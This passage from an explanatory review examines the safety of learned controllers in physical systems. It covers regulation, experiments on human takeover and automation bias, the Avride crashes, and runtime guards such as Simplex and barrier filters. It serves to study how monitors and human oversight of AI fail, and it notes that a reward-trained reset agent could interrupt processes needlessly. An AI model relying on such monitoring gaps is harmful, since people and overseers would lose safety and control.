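- Consider whether AI is the right tool for the job, and what it needs from data and suppliers.
- Set up governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
- Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies are firmest about language models, which they think "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Their main reason is that such models can produce false but plausible information. They expect language models to be used mostly in business systems, perhaps on data exported from the plant, and simpler predictive models to be used closer to the equipment. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection to the plant's controls.

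According to CISA and its partners, people remain responsible for functional safety whatever tools they use. The agencies want a person involved in critical decisions, limits on AI that actively controls equipment, and operators who keep up their manual skills. They also recommend teaching staff to check AI output against other sources, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. If the AI's performance falls below a set threshold, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control.

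For the reactor, this could mean that the old controller takes over and returns the target temperature to 80 degrees whenever the model fails a check. Engineers would have to test this switchover, because a sudden change of target can disturb the process. If one model sets targets for 60 controllers, they would also have to test what happens when all 60 switch at once.

The agencies give the example of a company that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. That leaves people plenty of time to inspect the generator and disagree with the prediction. The only risk they list in this example is replacing equipment too early, but a missed fault could be much more dangerous. They warn elsewhere that operators who rely on AI may overlook problems it misses.

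The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning a version of its general AI risk framework for critical infrastructure. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note dated 7 April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) want it to cover predictable behaviour, explanations, safe failure and "graceful degradation", which means that a system loses performance gradually instead of stopping all at once. One of their examples is an optimiser that degrades gradually while alerting its human supervisors.

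The concept note announced the work and invited contributions, so it does not yet set requirements for plants. It emphasises deterministic behaviour, where the same input always gives the same output. This would make tests repeatable but would not prevent errors that every copy of a system shares.

### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 to products ranging from industrial robots to lawnmowers. Manufacturers can assess the safety of most machines themselves, but they need an independent assessor if machine learning gives a safety component "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A camera system that keeps learning how to recognise workers clearly fits this description. People could disagree about whether it also covers a model that stopped learning before the machine was sold.

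The Regulation also requires the control systems of such machines to keep them within their defined task and movement space. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Autonomous mobile machines must be able to alert a remote supervisor to danger and let that person stop them.

The requirement for an independent assessor mainly affects AI at TR 5469's level A1. If a learned model only plans a robot's ordinary movements, and a conventional light barrier stops the robot when someone comes near, the model is not a safety component, so the requirement does not apply. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions, which many safety engineers would welcome. It could also discourage manufacturers from using an AI camera system that would protect people better than the light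 barrier.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI. As adopted in 2024, the Act includes in this category AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, if those products need an independent assessment. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and monitor their systems after sale. Cars are on a separate list, and the Act's duties can apply to them only through future vehicle rules.

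An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The 2024 text listed machinery among the products to which the duties apply directly, so machine builders need to check whether the amended text still does. Either way, the Machinery Regulation's own requirements start more than 18 months before the later date.

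### Objections from a company and from researchers

In *ARC-2*, a draft paper from the company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt (2026) argue that approval before deployment is not enough for robots. A robot's surroundings can change while its software stays the same, for instance when a warehouse moves its shelves and hires more people. The original approval then no longer applies to the place where the robot works. They propose monitoring both the robot and its surroundings, and repeating the certification if either changes too much.

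Eide and Holt also object to judging a robot by its average score. A robot that averages 0.85 out of 1 but once fell to 0.20 may be more dangerous than one that always scores 0.60. But if a robot's permissions depended on its lowest score ever, it would eventually lose them all because of faulty sensors. Eide and Holt would therefore confirm a bad reading before acting on it. Their proposal is mostly a design, and its thresholds would need testing on real robots.

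Under the AI Act, a supervisor must be able to stop a high-risk system safely. This requirement is difficult to apply because taking authority away from an AI system is different from stopping the machine it controls. If a robot is lifting a patient out of bed, cutting its power may be the worst response. A safer design would stop the model from making new decisions while a simple controller lowers the patient.

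A certificate for meeting ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, does not show that a company's physical systems are safe, as Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) point out in *CEDAR-42001*. They scored the audit of a hypothetical operator of autonomous vehicles in more detail. Nearly 90 percent of the audit items conformed to the standard, but only 34 percent of those reached the paper's highest category of assurance. Because the operator is hypothetical, these percentages show how far conformity and assurance can differ, but not how often they do in real companies.

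### How the texts deal with speed and scale

| Text | Status | Speed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Advice | Partly: warns that human supervision may not be enough | Only shared failures within one system |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Only through the vehicle's own requirements | Partly: monitoring after sale |
| AMLAS | Voluntary method | Only if engineers set a time requirement | Not directly |
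| CISA and partners | Voluntary guidance | Yes: warns that problems can escalate before operators notice | Briefly: failures that spread between linked systems |
| Sheh and Stanley | Plan | Not directly | Not directly |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027 | Partly: alerts and remote stops for autonomous mobile machines | Not directly |
| AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties postponed | Partly: human oversight and a way to stop | Partly: monitoring after sale |

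Where the standards and laws deal with speed, they mostly rely on a person who can step in. The AI Act requires human oversight to be effective, but it has no equivalent of the calculation that process engineers use for alarms. In the earlier motorway example, the supervisor had 1.2 seconds to act, so a stop button would not help much. Assessors could ask manufacturers to show that a person can respond before the hazard occurs, and to add an automatic safeguard if not.

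Scale gets less attention, perhaps because safety engineers usually assess one machine or one type of machine. The same approval could therefore cover ten machines or 10,000, even though 10,000 would have a thousand times as many dangerous failures.

Monitoring after sale helps manufacturers find a fault that several machines share, but only after it has started to cause trouble. A rule aimed at the risks of scale could require manufacturers to install each update on a few machines first, and to show that they can stop or restrict the whole fleet if the update turns out to be dangerous.

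## Experiments on people who supervise fast automation

Many of these standards and laws rely on a person to step in when automation fails. Researchers have tested how well people can do this, mostly with drivers in simulators. The results depend heavily on whether the person gets a warning, and how early.

### How a takeover trial works

In a typical trial, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself along a motorway. The volunteer watches a video, reads or does a memory task. Then the car approaches something it cannot handle, such as two crashed cars blocking the lane, and a tone signals the volunteer to take over. Sensors record when the volunteer first brakes or steers.

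The time budget runs from the tone to the point where the automation reaches its limit, which may be the moment of collision. The takeover time is how much of that budget the driver uses before acting. Some researchers treat it as ending when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in their review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, use the first deliberate input instead, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent. They point out that drivers get their hands back on the wheel about equally fast in very different situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex.

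### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the usual reference, a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 79 metres. Averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry.

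The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures only how much the averages differed between conditions. Individual drivers also differ, and a few are much slower than the rest. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that collisions are outliers, so an average can look safe even when the slowest drivers are unsafe.

In one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers who were talking on the phone in heavy traffic had 7 seconds to take over. They needed 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, as reaction times often do, about 1 driver in 20 would have needed more than 6 seconds, leaving less than a second to avoid the obstacle.

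Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments. Drivers holding a phone or tablet needed 1.33 seconds longer to take over than those who were not, and a car at 65 mph travels 39 metres in that time. A visual task that left their hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. In a handful of studies, they responded 1.41 seconds faster when the warning included a sound or vibration than when it was purely visual. Age had no consistent effect.

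Drivers also act faster when the situation is urgent, taking an average of 2.25 seconds in the most urgent conditions and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. In the earlier example of a stationary car 100 metres ahead on a motorway, the supervisor had 1.2 seconds to press the brake, so a driver who took 2.25 seconds would hit the car at about 47 mph.

Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers that found a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably testing the cars and expecting to intervene. Simulator volunteers also know that something is likely to happen within the hour. An ordinary owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for six months may be slower than either group.

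### Understanding takes longer than reacting

A driver who has started to brake may still not know what the surrounding traffic is doing. In one experiment in the review, drivers who had 7 seconds to respond made their first input after 2.89 seconds on average, but they understood the situation poorly.

Nobody has a single agreed measure of how long understanding takes. The closest substitute is the time budget that researchers recommend after watching drivers succeed and fail. Liang and colleagues compared these recommendations with takeover times in ten studies. The drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to act, and the recommended budgets left them another 6 seconds after that, for a total of 8.65. The table converts these times into distance:

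| What the driver does | Time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes for an obvious red stop sign | 0.87 s | 12 m | 25 m |
| Takes over, average of all conditions | 2.72 s | 38 m | 79 m |
| Takes over, average while holding a device | 3.61 s | 50 m | 105 m |
| Takes over with the average recommended budget | 8.65 s | 120 m | 251 m |

The first row is close to a pure reaction time, because participants knew from the stop sign exactly what to do. The last row includes time to look around, choose a response and steady the car.

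The 6 extra seconds could be an underestimate. In eight of the ten studies, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or an even longer one, so they may not have found the point where more time stopped helping. But if a warning comes very early, drivers may see nothing wrong, take it for a false alarm and ignore it. One team that tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds considered 10 seconds acceptable.

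### Noticing a failure without an alarm

Drivers received a request to take over in 486 of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues analysed. Such tests suit cars that detect their own limits. A perception model that fails to recognise a stationary lorry may give no warning, because its output looks the same as it would on an empty road. The driver then has to notice the failure unaided, perhaps after hours without a problem.

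Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth, who was studying why British radar operators missed submarines, had people watch a clock hand that moved one step a second and occasionally jumped two. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second. This decline in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement.

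People catch fewer automation failures when they have other work to do. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave 24 volunteers two manual tasks in a simulated cockpit while automation monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught only about a third of the missed faults when the automation's reliability was constant, but about four-fifths when it kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. People seem to stop checking automation that performs steadily, which is a problem for designers who want steady performance.

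Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it on 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. Half had an aid that told them when something needed attention. The researchers told the students that the aid was not perfect and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without one. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

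The students failed to notice 41 percent of events, about four times the failure rate of one in ten that process engineers assume for an operator's response to an alarm. Trained operators might do better than students, but the successful drills that Bridges and colleagues reported did not test whether operators would notice an event.

Professional experience does not remove automation bias. Mosier and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator in 1998 and found the same kinds of error. Some pilots later remembered seeing warning signs that had not been there, which is a reason for accident investigators to be careful with an operator's own account.

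### One person, several machines

A company that runs driverless cars or delivery robots saves little if each one needs its own supervisor. Roboticists estimate how many machines one person can handle from how long a machine can run unattended and how long each intervention takes:

number of machines = 1 + (time unattended ÷ time per intervention)

If a robot runs for 5 minutes on its own and then needs 30 seconds of help, the formula gives 11 robots per person. This is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that the robots need help one after another and that the person switches between them instantly.

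In 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation in which one person redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. Performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles. They compared this with studies of air-traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They also proposed, as a more general limit, that performance declines once a person is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

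With that limit, one person could supervise 7 of the robots instead of 11. The control room of 20 people in the earlier fleet example would exceed the limit on a normal day, at 83 percent, and would need 24 people to get below it. How many machines one person can supervise in a real fleet depends on how often they need help and how hard the problems are, so the figures for robots and missiles, 7 and 12, are a poor guide for driverless taxis.

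Outsiders have trouble checking what companies do in practice. US Senator Markey (2026) questioned driverless-car companies about their remote staff, called the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators", and asked the road-safety regulator to investigate.

### The Avride crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 6 May 2026 into Avride, whose self-driving cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas. The case offers a rough check on the laboratory results. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which announced the investigation, Avride's cars had been in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. They had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury. In every crash, the software was driving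 and a safety operator was in the driver's seat.

Only one of the reports mentions that the operator tried to intervene, according to Jones's *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, written for the Texas broadcaster KERA. In some of the 16 crashes, other drivers turned into the cars, so better supervision might not have prevented them all.

Avride recalled the software in August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company describes sudden sideways movements, such as merging into an occupied lane, that left the operator with "inadequate time to intervene effectively". The report covers 223 vehicles and attributes the problem to software that could carry out inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence". A system that requests help only when its confidence is low would not do so in these cases.

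At 30 mph, the car that steered three degrees off course in the earlier example would cross the lane marking in 1.3 seconds. Drivers in the real-car data needed an average of 1.14 seconds to take over, so a typical driver would have less than 0.2 seconds left to steer back.

The crash reports cannot show how often Avride's operators succeed, because a successful intervention leaves no crash to report. The 16 reports would look the same whether operators had prevented 304 other crashes, a success rate of 95 percent, or only four, a rate of 20 percent. Operators may also have tried to intervene in crashes whose reports mention no attempt. Avride reviewed its records of near misses and of occasions when the software stopped driving, which might settle the question, but the recall report gives no figures from them.

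The crashes show that a trained person at the wheel is not enough to prevent this kind of error. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* records an earlier crash with a safety driver aboard, in which a test car struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Can better design make supervision work?

Some researchers think good displays, training and alerts can make supervision effective. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) accept that autonomous systems act faster than people can react, but argue that designers can still build in human control. They would make systems easier to understand and give AI less authority as the risk increases, with people making the final decision in high-risk operations. Leaving the final decision to people works when the decision can wait, but not for emergency braking.

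The experiments provide some support for better design. Audible warnings and practice each save a second or more. Liang and colleagues propose that cars also adapt the warning to the driver:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

For example, a camera might detect that the driver is holding a phone. The car could then predict a takeover time of 3.6 seconds, add a 6-second buffer and give the warning 9.6 seconds ahead. At 65 mph, that is about 280 metres before the problem. A car can give that much warning before the end of a mapped motorway section, but not before an obstacle that its sensors first detect at 100 metres. The method also needs accurate predictions of takeover time, and researchers are still working out which measurements of the driver are reliable enough.

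Alerts depend on the system detecting its own failures. In July 2026, the US regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla for more information about how its driver-assistance system performs in fog, glare and similar conditions. According to *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA is concerned that the system may not detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and may not alert the driver in time.

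The opposing view is that a human supervisor is often there to take the blame. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, favour human oversight, but they warn that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They say a supervisor needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to change the outcome. Avride's operators had a steering wheel and brakes, but had no time to use them during a sudden lane change.

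Telling people they are accountable does not seem to be enough to make them better supervisors. In their experiment with airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues told some that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference to their errors. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often, so attitude may matter, but an employer cannot create that attitude just by adding the duty to a job description.

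Much of the disagreement arises because people have different tasks in mind. A reactor operator who has practised the response and gets a clear alarm 20 minutes before the danger point is well placed to prevent harm. So is a driver whose car gives ample warning before it leaves the motorway, especially if the car can stop safely when the driver doesn't respond. The critics have a stronger case when the failure is silent and develops within a second or two, or when several machines need the same person at once. Better training cannot do much about the last case if there are too few people.

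Avride's first remedy was to limit the software. Updates released between January and March 2026 restrict sideways movements and block lane changes that might cause a conflict. A later update, still reaching the fleet in August, warns the operator of a possible collision. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which a safety operator provides, from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many decisions and redesign the system. Developers have days or weeks to find a problem that an operator would have to catch in about a second, but they may need several crashes to see the pattern.

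## Experiments with guards around learned controllers

A safety operator with about a second to act will miss many sudden errors, but a computer can check every command before it reaches the brakes or the motor. TR 5469 recommends such safeguards around AI. Researchers have built them around learned controllers and measured how many accidents they prevent and how much they interfere with the controller's task.

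### The Simplex design

The best-known runtime guard is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have since applied the idea to aircraft flight control and spacecraft. It has three parts: a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple backup controller that engineers can prove safe, and a monitor that switches between them. Many times a second, the system goes through the same steps:

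1. Sensors measure the state of the machine.
2. The learned controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still recover from the present state.
4. If it could, the learned controller's command goes through. If recovery is in doubt, the backup takes over.
5. The learned controller gets control back once the machine is well inside the safe region.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup can be much less capable than the learned controller. A delivery robot's backup might only be able to brake.

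The hard part is working out which states the backup can recover from. For the reactor, with its limit of 110 degrees, this depends on both the temperature and how fast it is changing. Suppose full cooling takes three minutes to have an effect. If the temperature is rising by one degree a minute, the monitor can switch to the backup as late as 107 degrees. If it is rising by four degrees a minute, the monitor has to switch by 98.

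In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the design on a pole that a motor balances upright at the end of a rotating arm. The learned controller was a neural network with 769 adjustable numbers, trained in simulation. The backup was a standard controller whose command is proportional to the error. The monitor calculated an index every 2 milliseconds from the angles and speeds of the pole and arm. The index is 0 when the pole is balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup should be able to recover.

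The backup took over when the index reached 1, and the network regained control only when the index fell below 0.1. With a single threshold, control might have switched rapidly back and forth between the two. When a strong push sent the pole towards a fall while the network was in control, the monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pole. This was a demonstration and didn't measure how often the backup succeeded over many trials.

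The monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. In 10,000 samples, sending measurements to the network and getting a command back took between 0.3 and 3.98 milliseconds, within the 4-millisecond limit. Strictly, a monitor should also predict the next state before it lets a command through, because one bad command could make recovery impossible before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time and relied on a cautious estimate of the recoverable region.

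With a cautious estimate, the backup sometimes takes over when the learned controller was doing no harm. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) reduce these unnecessary takeovers for mobile robots by choosing among several backups, each with its own recoverable region. Their robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and choosing a backup took at most 4.13 milliseconds.

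### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the learned controller completely for a while. A guard based on a control barrier function instead changes each command as little as it can. Engineers define a quantity, h, that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. Every command then has to obey this rule:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The engineers choose α, which determines how quickly a command may use up the remaining safety margin. Suppose h is the distance between a robot arm and a glass, and α is 10 per second. At 10 centimetres, the arm may approach the glass at up to 1 metre a second. At 1 centimetre, the limit is 10 centimetres a second, and at zero the arm may not move any closer, though it may always move away.

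If the learned controller's command breaks the rule, the guard calculates the closest command that satisfies it. When there are several obstacles, each has its own rule, and the command must satisfy them all. In theory, h then never falls below zero. The proof assumes that the guard has exact positions, that the machine responds as the equations predict, and that at least one command the machine can execute satisfies every rule.

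### A braking guard

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, then slow the car at 6 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is:

15 × 0.5 + 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

For this guard, h is the gap to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. When the gap is 40 metres, h is 13.75 metres and the learned controller can drive as usual. When the gap falls to 26.25 metres, h is zero and the guard must brake at full force, whatever the learned controller commands.

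A guard that checks ten times a second needs a little more room, because the car covers 1.5 metres between checks. If the guard brakes 1.5 metres late, the car hits the obstacle at about 15 km/h. An error in the guard's equations can matter more. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 35.6 metres to stop. If the guard still brakes at 26.25 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h.

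The barrier rule would intervene before h reaches zero. At a steady 15 metres per second, h falls by 15 metres every second. With α at 1 per second, the rule allows this only while h is at least 15, so the guard starts to slow the car at a gap of 41.25 metres. With α at 5, it starts at 29.25 metres and has to brake harder. The guard intervenes more often with α at 1 when the learned controller was about to brake anyway.

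### How many accidents the guards prevented

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) put a barrier guard around a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The simulated arm had to move objects without disturbing another object nearby, such as a glass. The experiment had six conditions with 624 runs each. The nearby object stayed still in one condition and moved in different ways in the other five.

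The arm moved the object by more than a millimetre in 65.6 percent of runs without the guard and 27.3 percent with it. Counting only runs in which the robot touched the object, the figures were 53.9 percent without the guard and 13.2 percent with it. The arm completed its task in 62.9 percent of runs without the guard and 61.4 percent with it. That difference could be due to chance, but the test could not rule out a real loss of a few percentage points.

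In a separate test with stationary objects, the arm avoided the object but failed to finish its task in 21.9 percent of runs with a version of the guard, compared with 1.5 percent without it. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because the unguarded arm hit the object in 83 percent of runs, which left few runs where it could avoid the object and still fail the task.

Better perception would have prevented only some of the remaining collisions. In one condition, the object moved 30 centimetres away during the task. The collision rate was 46.0 percent without the guard, 22.4 percent with it, and 18.4 percent when the guard received the object's exact position and shape. The guard did not allow for the object's speed, covered only part of the arm, and used approximate equations for the arm's motion. If no command satisfied every rule, it let the model's original command through.

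*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) found similar limits in a simulation with 20 obstacles. A barrier guard reduced collisions from 19.4 to 10.8 percent of runs. With many obstacles, the rules can conflict, and a machine with limited power may be unable to obey them all. Penalizing violations of the barrier rule during training reduced collisions only to 15.6 percent when used alone.

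A guard can work almost perfectly on a simple task. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned controller balanced a pole on a simulated cart. The system was in an unsafe state in 23 percent of time steps without a guard and in none with one, and the controller's performance score hardly changed. These results are averages over only three training runs with the guard and three without.

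| Test | Unsafe events without the guard | With the guard | Share remaining | Performance without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, six conditions | 65.6% of runs | 27.3% | 42% | 62.9% and 61.4% of tasks completed |
| Real arm | 11 of 16 runs | 3 of 16 | 27% | 13 and 11 of 16 tasks completed |
| Simulation with 20 obstacles | 19.4% of runs | 10.8% | 56% | 80.6% and 89.2% of runs successful |
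| Simulated cart and pole | 23% of time steps | 0% | None seen | Scores of 88.5 and 88.6 |

The second row comes from Agarwal's trial on a small physical arm, and that trial was too short to give a precise rate. These tests deliberately put hazards in the robot's way, so the percentages do not predict accident rates in ordinary use. The share of unsafe events that remained with a guard in place is more informative. It was between 27 and 56 percent for the guards in the first three rows, while the earlier calculation for a fleet of cars assumed a guard that misses one dangerous error in 10,000.

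### When the guard confuses the controller

A learned controller may perform worse after a guard intervenes because the guard has moved the machine into a position that was rare in training. In a sorting task near a person, a robot with a barrier guard succeeded 43 percent of the time, according to *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025). The guard pushed the robot aside, and the learned controller often could not recover. The robot succeeded 80 percent of the time with a guard that kept it on its planned path and changed only its speed.

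*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that if a box is blocking the planned path, a robot that brakes along that path stops safely but never gets round the box. The paper's solution is to train the controller on demonstrations that complete the same task by different routes, so that it can continue the task after the guard has moved the robot. This makes the guard less disruptive, but engineers then have to retrain the controller and check it again.

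### When the guard cannot see the obstacle

Suppose the guard in the braking example gets the gap from the same camera model as the learned controller, and the model does not detect a pedestrian 26.25 metres ahead. The nearest object it detects is a lorry 80 metres away. The guard calculates that h is 53.75 metres and lets the car continue, and the car reaches the pedestrian in 1.75 seconds. If the model detects the pedestrian only when the gap is 15 metres, the guard brakes at once, but the car still hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. The guard's equation and program are correct in both cases.

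In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) contrast two approaches to safety. Under the trustworthiness approach, developers try to make the learned component reliable through training and testing. Under the dependability approach, which they favour, engineers place as little trust in it as possible and surround it with simpler systems that they can verify. The main difficulty they see with guards is that engineers may still have to trust a learned component. A guard for a self-driving car, for example, often needs AI to perceive the road.

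The experiments separate the information a guard uses into two parts. The first describes how the world works, such as how far a car travels while braking, and engineers can write and check it. The second describes what is currently around the car. If a learned model produces that second description, engineers can verify the guard's calculations and still not be sure that the car is safe.

In Agarwal's experiment, a language model named the object that the guard should protect. In 6 of 624 runs, it chose a wrong but plausible phrase, so the guard protected a different object. These errors were not visible in the average collision rate.

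A monitor can also check for signs that perception is failing. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested one on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Once the detector had identified a pedestrian within 30 metres, it was required to keep detecting them with high confidence in at least 90 percent of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed this requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of them.

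In the two cases it missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". A simulator can check this because it has a record of which objects are pedestrians, but a car on the road would need another source of that information.

The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. With so few tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, a car that met ten such scenarios a day and braked at every alarm would stop needlessly about every three days.

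### Three ways to reduce the dependence on AI

If the braking guard has its own radar to measure the gap directly, it can act at 26.25 metres even when the camera model misses the pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor because learned components are prone to shared faults. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, applied the Simplex idea to faults in obstacle detection.

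Bloomfield and Rushby agree that different sensors should help but doubt that anyone can demonstrate by how much. A few shared causes of failure can outweigh everything else, as with the beta factor for shutdown channels. A simple guard is also crude. A car's main system might correctly identify a cardboard box as safe to drive over, while the guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard.

For this reason, they suggest a middle layer, as in nuclear plants. There, a control system runs the reactor, a limitation system corrects it when it nears the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system acts only if both have failed. In the car, a second learned system with its own sensors might have changed lanes to avoid the box. The simple guard would then rarely have to act, though it would still be the only layer with strong assurance.

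Engineers can also restrict where the system works. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track needs far less perception than one in mixed traffic. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the operating domain into small parts, each with its own guard. In slow traffic, the guard might use radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use cameras and conventional software to scan further ahead, and slow the car earlier. The car then needs a detector to recognise which part it is in, and that detector needs strong assurance too.

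The third option is to guard a quantity that instruments can measure without interpreting a scene. A drone's navigation system can detect whether the drone has left its permitted airspace, and conventional software can steer it back. The balancing pole suited Simplex partly because sensors on its joints measured the angles directly. The reactor is similar, since a thermometer can measure its temperature. The objection is therefore much stronger for cars in traffic than for most process plants, although a plant's sensors can also fail.

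### An agent that reboots industrial equipment

Some learned controllers act on the plant's computers instead of its valves. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent to defend an industrial network against hackers by resetting equipment. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, described the agent as deciding "whether to reboot a live process". Le and Stadler tested the agent on a software replica of a network with three supervisory computers and two water tanks.

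Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network traffic and estimates how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its password and network address, which removes the intruder but can interrupt the process.

Le and Stadler trained the agent with penalties. It loses 10 points per period for each tank under an attacker's control, 3 for resetting a tank's process, and 12 for resetting everything. Against three kinds of simulated attacker, the best version did almost as well as an agent that could see everything the attacker did. But only the penalty discourages a harmful reset, and the researchers left operational safety for future work. Resets also take effect immediately in their model, so the agent never has to deal with a controller that is out of action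 for two minutes.

The penalties alone would justify many needless resets. When there is a 30 percent chance that an attacker controls a tank, the expected penalty for waiting one period is 3 points, the same as the penalty for a reset. If an agent always reset at that probability, seven in ten resets would interrupt a process that nobody had tampered with. The attacker would be part of the cause of any accident that followed an attack, but a false alarm could also cause an accident when there was no attacker.

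A guard could use the water level, which is easy to measure, to decide when a controller may be reset. Suppose a tank would overflow in 7 minutes if its controller stopped with the inlet open, and a restart takes 2 minutes. The guard might allow a reset only while at least 4 minutes remain before overflow, and never reset both tanks' controllers at once. It would need its own level sensor, because the controller's readings may be unavailable during the restart or false after an attack.

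### Designing the way out

A reset is a kind of stop, and stopping is not always safe. A Cruise driverless taxi made an accident worse by pulling over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. Emergency braking also does not address many hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. They also cite tests in which automatic braking systems for ordinary cars did not prevent side-on collisions at junctions.

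The guard therefore needs an exit state, the condition it should bring the machine to when it takes control away from the AI. Yang and Wang list three kinds. The machine can stop in a controlled way, continue under a backup, or carry on with reduced performance, as when a car slows down and leaves a larger gap. Which is best depends on the task and often on the moment. A robot that pours molten metal might need four different exits:

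| When the AI loses control | Result of stopping dead | Safer exit |
|---|---|---|
| The arm is empty and nobody is near | No harm | Stop |
| The arm is carrying a full ladle over a walkway | Molten metal hangs above the walkway | Move slowly to the nearest stand |
| The ladle is pouring | Metal keeps flowing and overfills the mould | Tilt the ladle upright, then hold it still |
| The arm has pinned a worker | The worker stays trapped | Release the pressure and back away |

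The right exit also depends on the reason for it. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) distinguishes a fault from a withdrawal of the AI's permission to act. If a manager withdraws permission while all the equipment is working, the robot can use its cameras to reach the stand, but if the cameras have failed, it needs an exit that works without them. Plants may already have some exits, such as valves that spring open or closed when they lose power, but engineers have to check that these cover the AI's tasks.

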